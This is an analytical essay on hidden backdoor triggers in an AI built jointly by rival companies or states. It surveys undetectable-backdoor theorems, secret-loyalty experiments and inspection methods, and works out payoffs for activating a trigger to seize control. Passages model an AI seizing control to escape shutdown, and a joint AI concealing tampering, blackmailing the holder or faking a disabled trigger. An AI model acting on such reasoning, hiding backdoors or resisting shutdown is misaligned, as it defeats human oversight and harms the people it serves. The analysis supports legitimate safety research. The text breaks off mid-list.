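# The Strategic Value of a Secret Trigger in a Jointly Built AI

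## Why rivals might build one AI together

Two companies can each build a very powerful AI system alone. If they do, each pays the full cost, each hurries because the other is hurrying, and the two systems may end up working against each other. So they build one system together. They agree on a compromise between their aims, train the system to pursue it, inspect the result, and then hand it the data, the machines and many of the decisions that each company used to keep to itself. But one company has hidden a trigger in the system, an input known only to its people that makes the system drop the compromise and work for that company alone.

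The single system in this story is a joint AI, and a merger is the agreement to build it and let it pursue a weighted compromise between both sides' aims. A trigger is a hidden input or a condition in the world that the system responds to, through a mechanism technically called a backdoor. The party that secretly controls the trigger is the holder, the other party is the partner, and using the trigger is activation. A holder could activate the trigger to seize control, threaten the partner with activation, or trade the trigger for a larger share of what the joint AI produces. These options exist only if rivals have a reason to build a joint AI.

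### Merging instead of trading

The argument for merging goes back at least to July 2008, when Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, sent a short message titled *trade or merge?* to a mailing list about advanced AI. Dai (2008) began with two corporations that want to cooperate. They can trade, but then they pay for haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging removes some of these costs but adds agency costs, which continue for as long as the merged company exists. These are the losses that arise when managers and employees pursue their own ends instead of the owners'.

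Two AIs face the same choice, but Dai thought merging might suit them much better. The argument treats each AI as having a utility function: a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the AI prefers. Call the two functions U_A and U_B. The AIs build a third AI that maximizes

U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

where the weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much A's aims count. If the two also disagree about how likely various events are, the third AI works with a weighted combination of their probabilities as well. Both then transfer all their information and physical assets to it.

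Merging spares AIs the monitoring that trading partners must keep up for as long as they trade. They need to verify only during the initial construction that the new AI will optimize the agreed function, and after that there is no employee with private goals to supervise. Dai also judged this check much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If this reasoning holds, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until a single agent remains.

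Dai considered a variant for minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. They could all adopt one utility function, provided that someone, perhaps a trusted third party, verifies and enforces the change. This process might stop when two blocs remain, because nobody outside them would be left to act as the third party. Two rivals who distrust everyone else lack a trusted third party from the start, so building a new system together is more attractive to them than each promising to change its own.

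The rivals depend heavily on one inspection. A trigger that no feasible test could find would pass it, and the partner would already have given up its assets by the time the holder used the trigger.

The main doubt about merging is that real AIs may have no explicit utility function to average. Dai's scheme suits a program whose goal is written out in one place. Developers train today's systems instead of writing them line by line, and whatever steers such a system's choices may be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can easily extract. One reply is that, even without an explicit function, it might be enough to find the part of each network that evaluates outcomes and train a new system on a weighted average of the two evaluations. That works only if the evaluating part can be separated from the rest, and the separation may be less clean in more capable systems. Another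 reply is that AIs with separable goals could gain a competitive advantage by merging, so designers would have a reason to build them. That may be true, but an AI that enjoyed the benefits of merging while keeping something back would gain even more.

The doubt seems to be a bigger problem for checking a joint system than for building one. Two parties can train a system toward a written compromise without stating a utility function, much as two governments can sign a treaty without one. But they can't read a trained network the way they could read a formula. They must rely on tests and partial inspection, and Dai's saving depended on a check that was both easy and conclusive.

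### Companies, states and AI agents

Dai had AI agents in mind. Merging is still a thought experiment for them, and it is appealing because they could do things people can't, such as pool their knowledge completely or examine a successor's design in full. Companies and states could also build a joint AI, but their circumstances differ from those of AI agents and from each other's.

Courts can enforce a contract between companies to build a joint AI, at least against breaches that somebody notices. But competition law may forbid the contract, since it restricts both mergers and looser coordination between rivals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* compares two options for developers who fear that their systems will clash. They can build separate systems with compatible features or build a single system together. Their fear is that even very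 capable systems can fail to reach a bargain. Each side may commit to a different division that seems reasonable, or one side may mistake a real threat for a bluff. In the Cuban missile crisis, both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to it.

A joint AI removes that bargaining between systems, and the Center on Long-Term Risk also expects an agreement to build one to be much harder to go back on. But a joint project is harder to run, because it needs a lasting administration for two teams that used to compete. An agreement on compatible features largely enforces itself, since neither side gains by departing from it. The author knew of no real case in which parties had merged, or built one system instead of several, to solve a coordination problem. They had settled on standards and conventions instead. The author still sees strong reasons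 for a joint system where the developers are few, private and aware of how much is at stake. The article does not consider a hidden trigger, which would let its holder go back on the agreement without the partner's knowledge.

No court can force states to keep their agreements, which makes merging both more valuable and more dangerous. Suppose two states both know that the first would have a 90% chance of winning a war against the second. They could avoid the war by holding a lottery with the same odds. But if the first state lost the lottery, it could fight anyway, and nobody could stop it. A merger would solve this problem if it left neither side with separate forces.

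Rival states sometimes cooperate on sensitive technology. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses historical cases to explain why. No state can manage certain risks alone. A leading state may also benefit from sharing a technology. For example, in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union. Other agreements reduce the chance of misunderstanding, as the Open Skies Treaty did by letting rival militaries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Some projects also require more money or expertise than one state has.

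That last reason is the closest to the case for a joint AI, and the record of such projects is mixed. The International Space Station combined American money with Russian experience of space stations. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that several rival powers are building together, is nine years behind schedule, and private fusion companies may overtake it. Several of the other precedents that the Center on Long-Term Risk lists were collaborations between allies, including Britain's entry into the American atomic bomb project and the Anglo-French airliner Concorde. None of these projects involved the parties handing over their own decisions to what they were building, as a joint AI would.

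Bucknall and colleagues also ask what rivals risk by working together on AI safety. The work might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, or expose secrets. It might also give a rival the opportunity to do harm, and their example is a backdoor in a system that the collaboration gives access to. They judge that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on research on verification methods and on shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or joint evaluation of models. Jointly building a frontier AI, a system at the leading edge of capability, would presumably be harder than any of these four.

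As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly known frontier AI that direct rivals built together. Companies have publicly cooperated in narrower ways. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models to each other for safety tests, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes as rare for such close competitors. A shared opponent helped bring OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes them sharing information, through an industry body they founded with Microsoft, to detect Chinese competitors who extract results from their models.

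*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that Washington and Beijing would hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for serious incidents, but did not make clear which incidents would count. In November, the US Treasury secretary said that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, in the same week that the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

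### Dividing the gain

Two rivals that want to build a joint AI still have to agree on who gets what. The split depends on each side's disagreement point, which is what that side would get if bargaining failed. Both sides know that a party with a good disagreement point can refuse a poor offer.

The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, turns this into a formula. Let the parties have a total T to divide, let d_A and d_B be their payoffs if they fail to agree, and let x be A's share, so that B gets T − x. The solution picks the x that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible:

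(x − d_A) × (T − x − d_B)

The two factors always add up to T − d_A − d_B, the surplus that the agreement creates. A product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so each side gains half the surplus:

A's share = d_A + (T − d_A − d_B) / 2

Nash derived the rule from four conditions: the parties leave no gain unused, parties in identical positions get identical treatment, changing the units of measurement does not change the outcome, and neither does removing options the parties would not have chosen. Negotiators can follow other rules, and two sides that insist on different ones may fail to agree. The disagreement matters much less when the total is freely divisible, because Nash's rule then gives the same split as the rule of equal gains and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which makes each side's gain proportional to the most it could have gained.

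If A and B have 100 to divide and each has a fallback of 30, the surplus is 40, and splitting it equally leaves each side with 50. If A's fallback rises to 40, A gets 55 and B gets 45. The split is the same if A's fallback stays at 30 and B's drops to 20. A party therefore gains half a point for each point it adds to its own fallback or takes away from the other's.

The weighted average in Dai's scheme produces a sensible compromise on its own only where each side's extra benefit shrinks as its share grows. If both sides instead value every extra unit of a divisible total equally, however much they already have, a joint AI that gives A's aims a weight even slightly above one half does best by giving A everything. At exactly one half, it has no reason to prefer any division to another. Where the extra benefit doesn't shrink, the parties have to write the division itself into the agreement.

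The Nash solution also assumes that the parties will keep their agreement. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces how game theorists came to see this as a problem. Cooperative game theory, which includes the Nash solution, studies what a group can achieve together. The economist Thomas Schelling asked in 1960 how people bind themselves to threats and promises, and Reinhard Selten observed in 1964 that the cooperative approach had assumed such difficulties away.

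Myerson adds a second warning, based on a game in which two people can each be friendly or aggressive. Each does best by matching the other, so mutual aggression can persist just as mutual friendliness can, even though it leaves both worse off. Rivals may likewise fail to merge even when a merger would benefit both, and suspicion of a trigger is one thing that could stop them.

### An illustrative set of payoffs

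The following numbers are invented. They put the choices on one scale so that we can calculate the value of a trigger, and they are not estimates for any real company or state.

| Outcome (illustrative) | Holder | Partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate development | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Honest joint AI | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Successful activation | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Failed activation | 10 | 50 | 60 |

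Nobody uses a trigger in the first two rows, so the labels "holder" and "partner" make no difference there. Separate development is the disagreement point. The honest joint AI adds 40 to the total because the rivals avoid duplicate work and a costly race, and the Nash solution is an equal split.

Successful activation gives the holder nearly everything. The partner gets 0, less than it would have had alone, because it has already transferred its assets and has no separate system to return to. The missing 10 represents what the seizure destroys or disrupts. If activation fails, the partner keeps the 50 it would have had from an honest joint AI, while the holder drops to 10, well below what it would have had by never joining. Assuming the partner keeps all 50 is generous, since a failed seizure could easily damage the joint AI for both.

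The numbers in the table assume that the rivals are equals, although a real merger might join a leader and a follower with very different fallbacks. They leave out the resources needed to acquire a trigger and the effects on customers, citizens and other states, who could lose heavily when one party takes control of a powerful AI. They also leave out the chance that the joint AI turns out badly for both sides by accident. Because each outcome is a single number, the table omits how long the parties wait for it and what they might do to each other afterwards. The scale also treats a fall from 30 to 0 as no larger than a rise from 30 to 60. A company facing bankruptcy might accept that, but a state facing the loss of its independence probably would not, and would demand far better odds before merging than the table suggests.

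## What makes a hidden trigger usable, and who can hold it

In the illustrative payoffs, successful activation gives the holder 90, compared with 50 from an honest joint AI. The holder gets the 90 only if the partner's inspection missed the trigger, later training left it working, the holder can still send the triggering input to the AI, and the AI can do something decisive once it switches sides. A trigger is even more valuable if nobody who sees it in use can copy it. Cryptographers have precisely defined some of these properties and proved that certain machine-learning models can have them, but the strongest proofs are about models far simpler than a joint AI would be.

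### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) formally defined these properties in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for judging loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past customers. But the company may have kept a secret key that lets it work out how to change a few unimportant details of any application so that the model approves it. Applications with those changes almost never occur by chance, so spot checks will miss them.

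The definition compares two training procedures. An honest one produces a model M, and a dishonest one produces a model M* together with a secret key. Let D be any test that examines a model and outputs 1 if it raises an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D(M*) = 1] − Pr[D(M) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and 1 over every other power of n. A test may raise as many alarms as it likes under this definition. It just raises them equally often for honest models, so an alarm tells the tester nothing.

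The strength of the guarantee depends on what the tester can see. Under black-box undetectability, the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Under white-box undetectability, the tester has a complete description of the model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Only the white-box version would protect a trigger in a merger between careful rivals, since both would own the joint AI and would insist on examining the model itself as well as its outputs.

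Both versions concern only the model. A partner could still learn of a perfectly undetectable trigger from an employee who reveals it, or from a record of a change that nobody can explain.

Non-replicability is a separate property. A backdoor is non-replicable if collecting examples of activated inputs gives someone who has the model but not the key only a negligibly better chance of producing a new activated input.

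### What the theorems guarantee

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that every procedure for training a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, has a backdoored counterpart that is non-replicable and black-box undetectable, meaning that testers who can only query the model have no feasible way to detect the backdoor. The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions). A tester who reads the weights may notice the backdoor but still has no feasible way to find an input that triggers it. A partner could therefore be certain that a trigger exists without being able to learn what it is.

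The white-box theorems give a stronger guarantee for a much narrower range of networks. They apply to two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, which is one layer of computing units between input and output. One theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. The other theorem assumes that it is hard to find a hidden, tightly connected group in a large random network. If these assumptions hold, no efficient test can detect the backdoor meaningfully better than guessing, even with all the weights and training data. However, anyone who sees one activated input can activate others, which is a drawback for the backdoor's holder. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

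Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, achieved both at once and extended their methods to language models. Their guarantee holds only where honest developers also obfuscate their finished models, which means rewriting them so that nobody can read how they work. Rivals who intend to inspect a joint AI have good reason to forbid that. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports that obfuscation this strong is still impractical. It also explains that the single-layer theorems do not carry over to ordinary large networks, because they apply only when the random distribution that honest weights come from is known, and nobody can write down that distribution for a model that has already been extensively trained.

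More recently, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a white-box result for networks with many layers. It limits how well even testers with unlimited computing power can tell backdoored models from honest ones. The limit is roughly the square root of m/n, where the first layer compresses its input from n numbers to m. If the layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, this is about 0.1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A tester sorting an even mixture of honest and backdoored models would then be right at most 55% of the time.

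But the networks must meet several conditions. For example, the first layer must consist of fixed random numbers, and later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. For any input, the holder can find a very different one that the model treats as nearly the same. This could get something past a recognition system, but it would not make an AI change sides. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger kinds of control are possible. They also report that one of the 2022 white-box backdoors, though undetectable, gave its holder no exclusive power, because someone without the key could produce a stronger effect than the key gave.

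None of these theorems provides a white-box undetectable trigger for a large language model trained in the usual way. That shouldn't reassure a partner much, because *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows that defence is impossible for defenders with realistic computing power when the class of possible models is rich enough to support obfuscation. Large neural networks can represent very complicated functions, so a partner can't expect one method to work against every trigger.

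A partner in a merger has one advantage over the bank. It can watch its rival train the joint AI, whereas the bank lets somebody else do all the training. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss protocols in which a trainer proves that it ran the agreed procedure. The proof must cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data, or the parties must generate those numbers together. Such proofs require considerably more computation than the training itself. They are also much harder to design when the trainer contributes expertise as well as machines, as both sides would in a merger.

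### Copying, lasting, reach and access

A holder who plans a single decisive seizure may not care whether the partner could copy the trigger afterwards. The risk of copying matters much more to a holder who wants to use the trigger repeatedly, or to demonstrate it to prove they have it.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit for triggers that enter a model only through the labels on tampered training examples, the type most studied in language models. If training can teach a model to recognise such a trigger, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn to recognise it too, by repeating the procedure. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and no setup produced a trigger that both worked and resisted reconstruction. But the defender needs examples of the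 trigger, and a holder who has never used it has supplied none. The theorem also concerns working out what the trigger is, not detecting that one exists.

An unused trigger has to last. Persistence, P, is the probability that it still works one period later. If P is 0.9 and each period is independent, the trigger has a 59% chance of working after five periods, compared with 17% if P is 0.7. These illustrative values show how quickly a modest risk of failure compounds when the parties keep updating their AI.

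Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any neural network has a counterpart of similar size that behaves identically but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A trigger in such a network would survive any amount of this training, but a partner who tried to improve the joint AI this way would notice that the training had no effect. Whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can survive further training is an open question.

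*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites earlier experiments on language models in which backdoors survived safety training, and training specifically against bad behaviour could hide a backdoor instead of removing it. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a specialised form of training that improved removal even when the defender did not know the trigger. So P depends on what the partner does to remove backdoors, and a partner who suspects nothing will probably do less.

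Reach is what the AI can do for the holder after activation. In the bank's case, the AI changes only one answer. Taking control of a joint AI's resources would require a long series of actions that nobody could specify in advance. Reach also depends on how much control the parties have given the AI. The same trigger would be far more valuable in a system that runs both companies' data centres than in a research assistant.

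Finally, the holder needs access. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical foreign intelligence service that has compromised a widely used coding AI. The service can use a secret passphrase because it already has people inside its target companies who can put the phrase where the AI will read it. A party to a merger might have such people at first but lose them later, as the joint organisation replaces staff and closes old accounts. Its partner can make access harder, even without finding the trigger, by keeping records that nobody can alter and requiring both sides to approve unusual instructions. These measures would work less well for an AI that reads messages and web pages from outside, since anyone could have written them.

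### Kill switches and secret loyalties

The mathematics behind a secret trigger can also be used openly. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) uses cryptographic backdoors to prove who owns a model, admit authorised users and trace leaks. Rivals could use a similar method to build an agreed kill switch into the joint AI. Both sides would know that the switch existed and who could use it, so they could allow for it when dividing the gain. The switch would also shut the AI down rather than make it work for one side, as a trigger does. A kill switch known to only one party would be closer to a trigger, because that party could threaten the other with it.

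Secret loyalties are harder to separate from triggers. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal AI as one that advances a specific actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. They call that actor the principal. Loyalties vary in how broad a range of situations activates them, and in how much the AI decides for itself what to do. These two dimensions give four extreme cases:

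| | Fixed action | Action chosen by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | One secret input produces one set response | One secret input makes the AI pursue the principal's interests as it judges best |
| **Broad activation** | The AI slants its answers in a set way whenever a topic comes up | The AI looks for chances to help the principal in everything it does |

The cryptographic theorems are about the top left cell. A holder who wants to take over a joint AI at a moment of its own choosing needs the top right one. In the bottom right cell, the loyalty is always active and needs no input, so it still works if the holder loses access. But the holder can't choose when it acts, and the partner may notice any time the AI favours the principal.

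Lamerton and Roger built small models that move some way from the top left towards the top right. They trained open language models of three sizes to favour a particular politician under certain conditions. The trained models were meant to encourage users who were already considering extreme acts on the politician's behalf. They did so in about 70% of test conversations where the conditions held, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where they did not. A simple fixed trigger with matched training worked almost every time, so more flexible behaviour may be less reliable. Encouraging a user is still far from directing a takeover, though, and more capable models might be more reliable.

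Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that fixed triggers were already feasible. They thought models still lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for a principal without a fixed trigger, but might develop them soon. Kwon and colleagues point to a milder case in a publicly available model. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said it had not intended this. The case shows that a model can defer to one person without a disclosed instruction to do so, but it is not evidence that anyone planted a loyalty.

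### What inspectors can find

In a merger, the partner's best chance to find a trigger comes before it hands over its assets. The simplest method is to question the model. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning models and gave the auditors different amounts of information. Auditors who did not know whom the model favoured never detected the loyalty, even when they knew what conditions activated it. When they did know, the best detection rate was 17% (5 of 30 responses), and it fell to 3% for models whose tampered examples made up only a small part of the training data.

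Two rivals have an advantage that most auditors lack, because each already suspects the other. Kwon and colleagues see a specific principal as an opening for defenders, who can check whether a model treats that actor differently from comparable ones. But the low detection rates show that knowing whom to suspect is not enough for detection. If an unknown employee holds the trigger rather than the rival company, the partner may also be testing for the wrong name.

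Questioning seems to work mainly on models that readily describe their hidden behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an automated auditor on 163 models that researchers had deliberately trained to have hidden biases. The more readily a model put its bias into words, the more often the auditor found it, with a correlation of 0.79. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, found that models could not name their own triggers at first, but often could after special training. The ability appeared within a few training steps. Shen and colleagues then used the recovered triggers to remove the unwanted behaviour and to block suspicious inputs, which they recognised with 95.6% accuracy. Their method assumes that the defender knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for. That is reasonable if the worry is that a model will ignore its safety rules, but a partner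 in a merger would have to guess what form a betrayal would take in a system that makes thousands of complicated decisions.

Inspectors can also look inside the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a scanner from Microsoft identified 36 of 41 models with triggers that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is impressive, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13, and false accusations between rivals could be damaging. The scanner looks mainly for fixed triggers and may miss those that vary with context. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier system would probably have.

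Noticing that a trigger is active may be easier than disabling it. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. They found internal features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but switching those features off rarely stopped the change of language. A partner might therefore be able to build an alarm for when the trigger is activated, but it would help only if someone could shut the AI down quickly enough.

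Some methods produce strong hints instead of proof. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) searches for inputs on which a suspect model may have been secretly trained. When a model's trigger was a deployment-related marker, the method ranked a group of deployment-related phrases first, although none of them set off the hidden behaviour. A partner with such a result would know roughly where to look, but the other side could plausibly say the result meant nothing.

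All these success rates come from models that researchers compromised themselves, and the results may not transfer. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared test models that showed the same hidden behaviour equally strongly but had learned it through different training methods. Tools for looking inside the models worked substantially better on some than on others, and a real holder would not choose a training method to make inspection easier.

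Checking the training data looks more promising. Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate samples of the data, and it picked out tampered examples even when they were a small share of the total, though less precisely as the share fell. However, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed in November that suspect data that is harmless on its own can become harmful when mixed with other data. In one experiment, a model trained only on suspect examples never showed the planted habit of answering in German. A related model, trained after the researchers added a large amount of clean data, answered in German in 72% of its responses to prompts with the trigger. The effects were similar but weaker for misaligned behaviour. Rivals building a joint AI might check each other's data separately, but the experiments suggest that they should also test models trained on the full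 mixture.

The partner may not need to find a trigger to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a backdoor nobody can detect can sometimes be removed or weakened. Their methods depend on properties of the correct answers, such as a known mathematical relation between the answers to different inputs. Many of a joint AI's decisions would have no correct answer of that kind. Another defence adds random noise to inputs so that small secret changes to them lose their effect. It works only if the defender knows roughly how large those changes can be, and a trigger holder who knows about the noise can prepare for it. Removal without detection still has a diplomatic advantage, because both sides could agree to it as a routine step without either accusing the other.

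### Who the holder is

So far the holder has been one of the two parties. A company or a state is well suited to the role because its people remain after the merger, even when the joint AI makes many of its decisions, and they can wait for a good moment to use the trigger. But somebody has to remember the secret, and officials and employees leave. Each time they pass the secret on, one more person could reveal it. If they tell nobody, the trigger may be lost.

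A small group inside a company or government may also hold the trigger without its leaders' knowledge. Banerjee and Aarne count insiders among the main threats, along with states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents. They note that in 2025 a single security researcher, working from outside the company, got a hidden way around the safety rules into DeepSeek's R1 model. One person inside a joint project would be far better placed to do this. The leaders could then sincerely but wrongly tell the partner that there was no trigger.

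An insider's incentives also differ from the company's. Suppose an employee has a 2% stake in the company's payoff. In the illustrative numbers, a failed activation reduces the company's payoff from 50 to 10, but the employee's stake only from 1 to 0.2. A successful activation might give the employee the whole 90. Prison would be a serious further loss for the employee, but a contract that penalises the company would hardly deter them. If the insider succeeds, both companies lose, so their leaders have a common interest in checking their own staff as well as each other's, for instance through mixed teams.

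The insider may also be the project's leader. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the heads of AI projects as the greatest source of risk, especially where they have replaced employees with AI systems that obey them. A chief executive could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, that generation could do the same to its successors, and no other human would need to know. This would avoid two of the holder's difficulties, because the loyalty would survive the replacement of one model by another and fewer people could expose it.

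For AI agents, survival is a more basic problem. If the two AIs in Wei Dai's scheme shut down after merging, neither remains to activate a trigger. One of them could secretly keep a copy of itself running, but the copy would need hardware that the original AI had promised to give up, and the partner could look for machines still in use. Alternatively, the trigger could fire automatically on a certain date or in response to an event.

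A trigger that fires by itself might suit an AI agent better than a company, because an AI that maximizes a utility function may not care whether it is there to see the result. If the trigger raised the weight on A's aims in the joint AI from one half to 1, A would get what it wanted even though it no longer existed. But A would have to choose the triggering condition in advance, without knowing what the joint AI would control by then or whether the partner had prepared a defence. Nobody could cancel the activation if the timing turned out to be bad. Nor could anyone use the trigger to threaten or bargain after the merger, since that requires a holder who can decide not to activate it.

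### The joint AI as a third player

The joint AI might discover the trigger itself. It would probably be more capable than either party's inspectors, and it might have the messages and records that both sides handed over. An AI agent that transferred all its memories would also transfer its knowledge of the trigger. It could delete that part first, but the gap might look suspicious. A cryptographic guarantee would still limit what the joint AI could learn from its own weights, as long as it could not solve the underlying mathematical problem, but would not hide evidence of the trigger in messages and records.

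The joint AI's next move would depend on its aims. Suppose it weights each side's payoff by one half. In the illustrative numbers, the honest arrangement gives each side 50, so it scores 50. Successful activation scores 45 and failed activation scores 30. An AI that protects its current goal would have reason to prevent both kinds of activation, and the simplest way is to remove the trigger quietly.

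The joint AI would have less reason to tell the partner about the tampering. If the report ended the merger and returned both sides to separate development, the score would be 30 at best. By this measure, the joint AI should prefer a successful seizure to an honest report that breaks up the merger. This result depends on the goal as much as on the numbers, because an equal weighting ignores how the total is divided. The parties could include a duty to report tampering in the agreement and train the joint AI to follow it, but the holder would take part in that training. It is also unclear whether a trained system would protect its goal so consistently.

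A joint AI that has its own aims and discovers the trigger could exploit that knowledge. It might threaten to expose the holder unless the holder gave it more freedom, or misbehave for its own reasons and let the partner blame the trigger. It could also disable the trigger but act as if it still worked, so that the holder went ahead with a seizure that was bound to fail. The holder would have trouble ruling this out, because testing the trigger on the running system means activating it, which the partner might notice.

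## Using the trigger once to take control

A holder who can't safely test its trigger has to decide whether to use it by estimating a, the probability that activation succeeds. With the illustrative payoffs of 90 for success, 10 for failure and 50 for keeping to the agreement, activation is better on average when

90a + 10(1 − a) > 50

This simplifies to 80a > 40, so a must exceed 0.5.

Several things have to go right for the holder to take control. Suppose there is an 80% chance for each of three steps: the trigger still works, the holder gets the input to the joint AI, and the AI then overcomes all resistance. If these chances are independent, the overall chance of success, a, is about 0.51, which barely justifies activation. At 75% for each step, a is about 0.42, and the holder does better by staying honest.

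The required probability also depends on what the holder would have left after a failed attempt. If it could return to separate development and get 30, it would activate the trigger at any a above one third. If it were left with nothing, the required probability would rise only to 0.56, because a holder that fails already loses most of its share. To deter it more strongly, a penalty would have to take assets outside the merger. For instance, a penalty that left the holder at −50 would raise the required probability to 0.71.

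At a = 0.5, activating the trigger leaves the holder's expected payoff unchanged but reduces the partner's from 50 to 25, which is less than the 30 the partner would have had alone.

### When a sure share is enough

These calculations treat every extra point as equally valuable, but many parties would rather have a certain 50 than even odds of 90 or 10. We can model this caution simply by valuing each payoff at its square root, so that four times the payoff is worth only twice as much. The honest share is then worth 7.07, success 9.49 and failure 3.16, so using the trigger is the better choice only if a exceeds about 0.62.

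A holder with satiable aims, meaning aims that limited resources can fully satisfy, needs much better odds. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagines an AI whose only goal is to make up to n copies of one genome. If n is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of the whole, because a trillionth has room for all n copies. If making n copies would take the entire universe, it prefers the gamble.

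With the illustrative numbers, a holder with no use for more than 60 points would activate only if *a* exceeded 0.8. A holder with no use for more than 50 would never activate, because it would gain nothing if it succeeded and lose 40 points if it failed.

It is unclear how common such holders would be. Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, argues that a wide range of goals lead to caution about gambling with resources, apart from a narrow class of exceptions. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, explores the opposite premise, an AI with insatiable goals for which each extra unit of resources becomes more valuable, without limit, as it grows more capable. A holder like this would still need *a* to exceed 0.5 in the illustrative case. But as the joint AI grew, any fixed penalty for failure and any fixed concern for the partner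 would shrink relative to the prize.

Satiable aims also restrain a holder only if it trusts the agreement. Salamon mentions this limitation for deals between humans and AIs, where humans might break their promise of a reward. If the holder that has no use for more than 50 points sees a one-in-five chance that the partner will cheat and leave it with nothing, its honest share is worth only 40 on average, and it would activate if a exceeded 0.75. Similarly, a state that wants only security might seize control because it doubts that half of a joint AI will keep it safe.

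Merely having a trigger is risky too. Let d be the probability that the partner eventually finds an unused trigger and treats its holder as harshly as one whose activation failed. A holder who never activates then expects 50 − 40d, and activation becomes the better choice when

a > 0.5 − 0.5d

If d is 0.4, a holder would activate even with only a 30% chance of success. It could escape the pressure to activate by removing the trigger, but it would have to tamper with the joint AI a second time, and the partner might notice. A holder whose chances are too poor to justify activation might threaten it instead.

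### Waiting for a better moment

Even a holder with good odds might do better to wait. Whether it should depends on what is likely to change.

If conditions stay the same over time, there is no reason to wait before using the trigger. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) studies an AI that receives a reward r each period and faces a probability p each period that humans will permanently shut it down. It can end that risk by seizing control, at a one-time loss of C. If the AI values a reward one period later at γ times its present worth, cooperating is worth r / (1 − γ(1 − p)) and seizing control is worth γr / (1 − γ) − C. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50r and seizing control is worth 99r − C, so seizing control is better if C is less than about 49 periods' worth of reward.

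The AI faces the same choice in every period, so it either seizes control immediately or never does. Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. If it could fail and leave the AI with nothing, the AI would need a success probability of about 0.51 for the attempt to be worthwhile, even if trying carried no other penalty.

A model from 2014 deals with changing circumstances. Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, ask when an attacker should use a secret way into a rival's computers, given that using it may reveal it. Their model carries over to a trigger with five quantities:

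- **Stakes (s)** are what the holder would gain by using the trigger in the current period. The holder knows today's stakes but only the odds of future ones.
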